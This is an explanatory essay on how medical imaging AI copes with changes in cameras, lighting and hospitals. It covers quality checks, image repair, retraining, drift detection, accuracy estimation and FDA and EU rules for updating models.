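Software can help by telling the photographer what is wrong with a picture. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of an AI Support Tool for Improving Telemedicine* (Vodrahalli, Ko and colleagues, 2022) describes TrueImage 2.0, a tool for patients who photograph their own skin for a remote appointment. The researchers started with 1,700 photographs that patients had sent to Stanford's dermatology service. Trainee dermatologists had rated 37.6% of these too poor for a clinical decision.

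TrueImage first estimates whether a picture is good enough. If it isn't, the software labels the fault as blur, poor lighting, bad framing or something else. For part of the lighting check, it divides the picture into 25 blocks and measures the darkest and brightest pixels in each. On stored photographs, the AUROC was 0.84 for blur but only 0.70 for lighting. Lighting may be harder to judge because a dark background does no harm, while a faint shadow across a rash can hide what the doctor needs to see.

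In a pilot study, 98 patients at two Stanford clinics photographed the skin problem they had come about. If TrueImage rejected a picture, the patient learned why and could try again, up to four attempts in all. Patients took 1.7 pictures on average and spent 30 extra seconds.

Three dermatologists later judged 34 of the 98 first pictures poor. After retakes, the number of patients with a poor picture fell by 56%, to about 15. The paper's abstract gives a larger fall of 68%, but that figure fits only the patients who eventually got a picture accepted (17 of 25). It leaves out 13 patients whose every attempt the software rejected. Nine of them had started with a poor picture, and the other four each took three more pictures unnecessarily, since the dermatologists considered their first one good.

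The pilot had no comparison group, and some patients might have taken a better second picture without the software. However, all of them could review and retake a picture before submitting it, so they were presumably satisfied with the first one. The study is weak evidence about bad light in particular, because lighting problems affected only 11.1% of the pictures, compared with 32.1% for blur, and Vodrahalli and colleagues note that clinics have better light than most homes. TrueImage also didn't tell patients how to correct a fault.

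Before the pilot, the team adjusted the quality-check software's threshold by hand, using pictures from the clinics, to counteract distribution shift. A quality check is itself a fixed model, so using it in a new clinic can cause errors, just as it can with the diagnostic model it protects.

### Setting the quality check

A stricter quality check accepts fewer unreadable photographs but also refuses more readable ones. Nderitu and colleagues measured this trade-off with a small network that scores how readable a retinal photograph is. The network takes up 48 megabytes and scores an image in 38 milliseconds, so it could perhaps run on the camera and avoid the slow uploads that the Thai clinics experienced.

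Researchers tried three thresholds on 3,261 photographs. One ophthalmologist's judgement was the reference standard, and a second graded the same photographs for comparison.

| Threshold | Readable photographs refused | Unreadable photographs accepted | All photographs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 554 | 66 | 40.3% |
| 0.23 | 267 | 139 | 29.2% |
| 0.15 | 195 | 185 | 25.6% |
| Second ophthalmologist | 215 | 281 | 23.3% |

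Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.23 lets through 287 more readable photographs and 73 more unreadable ones, or about four readable photographs for each unreadable one. Lowering it further, to 0.15, lets through only 1.6 more readable photographs for each additional unreadable one.

The network agreed with the first ophthalmologist more closely than the second ophthalmologist did (a kappa of 0.69 at the two lower thresholds, against 0.59), but the comparison favoured the network because it had been trained on the first ophthalmologist's labels. Nderitu and colleagues also had no photographs from another programme to test it on.

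They didn't measure how many diagnoses would be missed at each threshold, but an invented example can illustrate the possible loss. Suppose each photograph comes from a different patient, and 5% of patients have referable disease in both the readable and unreadable groups. About 163 patients would then have the disease. Suppose also that the diagnostic model finds 95% of cases in readable photographs and 50% in unreadable ones.

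| Threshold | Patients refused | Cases missed if refused patients see a specialist | Cases missed if they go home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,313 | 6 | 72 |
| 0.23 | 953 | 9 | 57 |
| 0.15 | 835 | 10 | 52 |

If every refused patient sees a specialist who finds any disease, the strictest check is the safest. It misses four fewer cases than the most lenient one but requires 478 more examinations. If refused patients go home, the order reverses and the strictest check misses the most disease. A developer therefore can't choose a safe threshold without knowing what the clinic does with refused patients. Partway through the Thai study, Beede and colleagues stopped automatically referring every refused patient.

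Retaking the photographs that the network refuses would help at any threshold. Nderitu and colleagues calculated that if the network prompted staff to do this, and 70% of the retakes of unreadable photographs succeeded, the number of unreadable photographs would fall by 62%. That figure assumes the middle threshold catches 88% of unreadable photographs, but by their own counts it caught 83% (686 of 825), which makes the reduction 58%. The 70% is also an assumption, and nobody in the study retook a photograph in response to the network.

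### Repairing the photograph

If the patient has already gone home, software may be able to repair a poor photograph. Shen and colleagues used their formulas for imitating stray light, blur and dust to degrade 13,000 good retinal photographs, then trained a network to turn each degraded picture back into the original. One part of the network learns to locate the dust spots, and another learns to trace the blood vessels and the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) so that the repair preserves them.

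They then spoiled other photographs and ran existing programs on them to trace the vessels and outline the disc and its central cup. Vessel sensitivity is the share of the true vessel area that the program found. The F-score measures how well two outlines overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Repair method | Vessel sensitivity | F-score for disc and cup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.735 |
| Local contrast adjustment | 0.591 | 0.861 |
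| Shen and colleagues' network | 0.600 | 0.890 |
| A method designed for underwater photographs | 0.524 | 0.724 |

The network had the best scores, but local contrast adjustment achieved most of the same gain without training. This old technique spreads out the brightness levels within small areas of a picture. The underwater method made both scores slightly worse than no repair, so a clinic can't assume that processing a picture is harmless.

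Vessels and discs are also much larger than the lesions that matter most in early retinopathy. The evidence on lesions consists of example pictures and a vote in which ophthalmologists, other clinicians and students compared repaired photographs. The network received 39.8% of the votes for lesion quality, more than any of the nine other methods. But a viewer who prefers one picture of a haemorrhage to another may not know whether the eye had a haemorrhage there. Shen and colleagues didn't report whether the repaired pictures led to better diagnoses.

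Small lesions are at risk because of how such networks are trained. Part of the training penalises the squared difference between the repaired picture and the original, added up over all pixels. If the network erases a lesion of nine pixels, each 0.1 darker than its surroundings, the penalty is 9 × 0.1² = 0.09. If it instead makes a picture of 512 by 512 pixels too bright by 0.01, which nobody would notice, the penalty is 262,144 × 0.01² ≈ 26. Training therefore penalises the unnoticeable error about 290 times as heavily as the erased lesion, which could lead to a missed diagnosis.

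Shen and colleagues found this problem in a network trained only on the squared difference, which smoothed away fine vessels and didn't preserve haemorrhages. They added a part to protect anatomy, but it learns vessels, disc and cup, not lesions. The part that detects dust could even do harm by mistaking lesions for dust.

A network can also invent detail. Where overexposure has wiped out the original, the network will usually fill in what looks like healthy tissue. Repaired pictures may still be useful to a specialist who can compare them with the originals. But if a quality check was run only on the repaired version, the danger would be the same as when the Thai nurses edited rejected pictures.

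### Changing the model

When the images can't be made more like the training data, developers can adapt the model to them. The easiest way is to move the threshold, which Roschewitz and colleagues did with only about 250 unlabelled mammograms. But a new threshold can't improve the model's ranking of patients, and it can go out of date, as it did after the Scottish software upgrade.

In *fine-tuning*, developers continue training the model on labelled images from the new clinic, which changes its weights. The model can then learn how disease looks in images from the local camera, but earlier test results no longer apply, so it needs a new test. Where disease is uncommon, that test requires many patients. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points either way, a clinic needs about 138 patients with the disease. If 4% of its patients have referable retinopathy, that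 means grading about 3,500 patients, in addition to those used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may also bring little improvement, as retraining seems to have left the sensitivity of the Punjab team's algorithm about the same.

The simplest way to try to make one model work everywhere is to train it on data from many hospitals. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the network trained on two hospitals' data scored highest at a third, although it had also learned to use the hospital each image came from as a shortcut. A more elaborate method, *domain generalisation*, is meant to prepare a model for hospitals that supplied no data. Another, *domain adaptation*, uses data from the new hospital, for example by giving more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones.

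Results from intensive care are discouraging. Jeanselme and colleagues describe a study in which several leading methods failed to improve predictions of death across the hospitals in eICU, a large American collection of intensive-care records. In another study, on records from a single hospital, such methods didn't help a model handle changes from one year to the next. In a third, logistic regression, a much simpler model, was among the best performers when it used features clinicians considered relevant.

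These studies used laboratory values and other patient records, so they don't show that the same methods fail on photographs. A new camera changes pixels in a fairly regular way, while hospitals also differ in whom they admit and which tests they order. Jeanselme and colleagues report that many of these methods have been criticized for assuming one particular kind of shift, when real hospitals differ in several ways at once. That criticism would apply to imaging too.

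Developers can also randomly alter the training images, which helped in Di Salvo and colleagues' corruption tests, but choosing the alterations is difficult. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) introduces ModelAuditor, a program that uses a large language model to choose them. The developer first enters where the model will be used. Two instances of the language model then debate which changes to test, such as dimmer light or stronger file compression. The program applies these changes to a sample of the developer's images, measures how much the model's performance drops, and writes a report with advice on retraining. An audit takes 5 to 10 minutes on a laptop and costs less than 50 cents.

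Kuhn and Buettner first tried ModelAuditor on a melanoma classifier that had done very well in a 2020 competition. Modest changes in brightness lowered the classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47, which means the share of melanomas it missed rose from 41% to 53%. According to ModelAuditor's report, however, it would miss one in three melanomas in typical clinic lighting. The measurement was useful, but a developer who read only the written summary would have underestimated the danger.

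They then retrained four network designs on tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin images, following the program's advice, and tested them on images from elsewhere. They report recovering 15% to 25% of the lost performance. On the tissue slides, the AUROC fell by about 7% at a new hospital, and retraining recovered at most 15% of the lost accuracy. If an AUROC dropped from 0.95 to 0.88, recovering 15% of the drop would raise it to about 0.89. They claim elsewhere in the paper that the method recovered most of the loss, which doesn't fit these figures. The comparison also favored the method, because the original networks had trained without any random alterations, so almost any sensible choice might have helped.

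The researchers also tried AutoAugment, a set of image alterations that others had optimised for everyday photographs. It helped somewhat on the tissue slides. But when they trained networks on skin images from Vienna and tested them on images from an Australian practice, those trained with AutoAugment did worse than those trained with no alterations. Mishra and colleagues' training on noisy skin pictures similarly reduced performance on clean ones. A change meant to make a model more robust can make it worse, and the developer may not find out without images from the clinic where the model will be used.

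### Watching the model after release

Kuhn and Buettner acknowledge that no list of simulated changes can be complete, and recommend monitoring a model continuously once it is in use. Clinics rarely have correct diagnoses in time to compare them with the model's results, so researchers have looked for warning signs in the images and in the model's scores.

*Drift detection* compares new images with older ones from a period when the model worked well. One method trains a second network to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds, the images have changed. Other methods take the numbers the model computes from each image and measure how far apart the two groups are.

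Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested whether such drift predicts a loss of accuracy in a fixed model that classifies small pieces of tissue slides as tumour or normal. Slides from three hospitals with the same type of scanner served as the reference, and slides from two other hospitals with different scanners represented new sites.

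| | First new site | Second new site |
|---|---|---|
| Drift by two of the measures | About 25 times normal variation | About 25 times normal variation |
| Drift by a third measure | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in AUROC | −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |

All the measures detected drift in the images at both sites, but the model's performance fell at only one. At the other it improved, even though the third measure showed more drift there. If that hospital had switched the model off whenever the images changed, it would have stopped using a model that still worked.

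Guan and Zhou then looked at how certain the model was. If p is its estimated probability of a tumour, their index is

confidence = 2 × average of |p − 0.5|

The index is 0 if every probability is 50% and 1 if every probability is 0% or 100%. Two images with probabilities of 90% and 10% give an index of 0.8, while 53% and 47% give 0.06. The index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the site where the AUROC dropped and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other, so it changed in the right direction at both sites.

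This evidence is promising but limited. Guan and Zhou divided each site into 20 batches and saw the same pattern in every batch, but batches from one site share a scanner and a staining method, so the experiment effectively compares two sites. Half of the images at each site showed tumours, but in practice the share of diseased patients can change, which alters the model's average confidence even if its accuracy stays the same.

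This table lists several ways in which drift, confidence and accuracy can fail to change together. The last two rows are hypothetical, and the third uses the invented network from earlier, which had learned to detect a scanner's printed mark.

| What changes | Drift in the images | Model's confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new scanner alters colours, but tumours still stand out | Large | Steady or higher | Holds |
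| A new scanner makes tumours and normal tissue look alike to the model | Large | Falls | Falls |
| Every image now has the printed mark | Small | Steady | Collapses |
| Graders start to count milder disease as referable | None | Steady | Falls |

Data can drift without reducing accuracy when the change affects features the model ignores or makes the classes easier to tell apart. Accuracy can also fall with little or no drift if a small change affects the one feature the model relies on, or if the meaning of the label changes. In those cases, the confidence index would not reveal the problem either, because the model's wrong predictions still have high confidence.

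In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) try to estimate a model's accuracy without knowing the correct diagnoses. If a model's confidence is well founded, about 90 of every 100 answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right, so its average confidence is an estimate of its accuracy. Since most networks are overconfident, the team's tool, MOVAL, first adjusts the confidence using older images with known labels. It makes a separate adjustment for each diagnosis, because a single one would mainly suit the most common diagnosis.

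The team tested MOVAL on three classification tasks. Two used small everyday photographs, mostly with artificial damage, and the third used images of skin lesions from seven outside collections. MOVAL's estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the best earlier method. Its estimates of sensitivity were off by an average of 15.8 points.

A hypothetical clinic shows why sensitivity is much harder to estimate than accuracy. Suppose a model flags 60 of 1,000 patients. Their adjusted probability of disease averages 80%, so about 48 of them should have it. The other 940 patients average 2%, so the model should have missed about 19 cases. Its estimated sensitivity is 48 ÷ 67, or 72%, and its estimated accuracy is 97%. But if the true risk among the 940 is 4%, the model has missed about 38 cases. Its accuracy is then still 95%, but its sensitivity,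 which matters most for screening, is only 56%.

The estimates were off by nearly 16 points on average, so a model with an estimated sensitivity of 90% could easily have a true sensitivity of 75%. MOVAL may still help users notice that something has gone badly wrong. Li and colleagues designed it mainly for acquisition shift, such as a change of scanner. They warn that it may fail if the patients or labelling rules differ from those in the older data, or if the relation between the model's confidence and its correctness changes. In severe cases, they recommend checking the estimate on a small labelled sample.

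For rare diseases, though, a small sample gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity. If 4% of patients have referable disease, 200 random photographs contain about eight cases, and a single miss changes the measured sensitivity by 12 points. An audit like the one by Brant and colleagues needs thousands of photographs. A clinic that can't collect that many can at least track the model's referral and rejection rates every month, which requires no diagnoses and would reveal a jump like the one in Scotland.

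### Rules for updating a model

Monitoring helps patients only if someone is allowed to act on the results, and a manufacturer can't freely change a medical device after a regulator has authorised it. In the United States, the FDA can authorise planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan must assess the risks of the changes, and the product must keep its intended use. A plan could, for instance, let a company reset a model's threshold at each hospital, using a fixed number of local images and a minimum sensitivity, but it wouldn't cover a repair that nobody had foreseen.

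The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes medical AI as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess the product. Manufacturers of such systems must manage risks throughout the product's life, keep records of how it operates, and monitor it after sale. Their data must also reflect the setting in which the system will be used, a requirement directly relevant to models trained without photographs from dimly lit clinics. As under the American scheme, manufacturers don't need a new assessment for changes they planned in advance and included in the original one.

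Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the group in which the 2024 Act placed medical devices. Until then, device law still applies to these products. Kuhn and Buettner's 2025 statement that European and American rules already mandated systematic audits of high-risk medical AI was premature for Europe.

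Under either system, whether a harmful update is stopped depends largely on the test it has to pass. Suppose a manufacturer tests a new version on 900 photographs from common cameras and 100 from an older one. Accuracy rises from 90% to 93% on the common cameras but falls from 85% to 70% on the older one. Overall accuracy still rises, from 89.5% to 90.7%, so the update passes a test of average accuracy. A clinic that owns only the older camera would go from 15 errors per 100 photographs to 30. A plan that set a minimum accuracy above 70% for each type of camera would have stopped the update.
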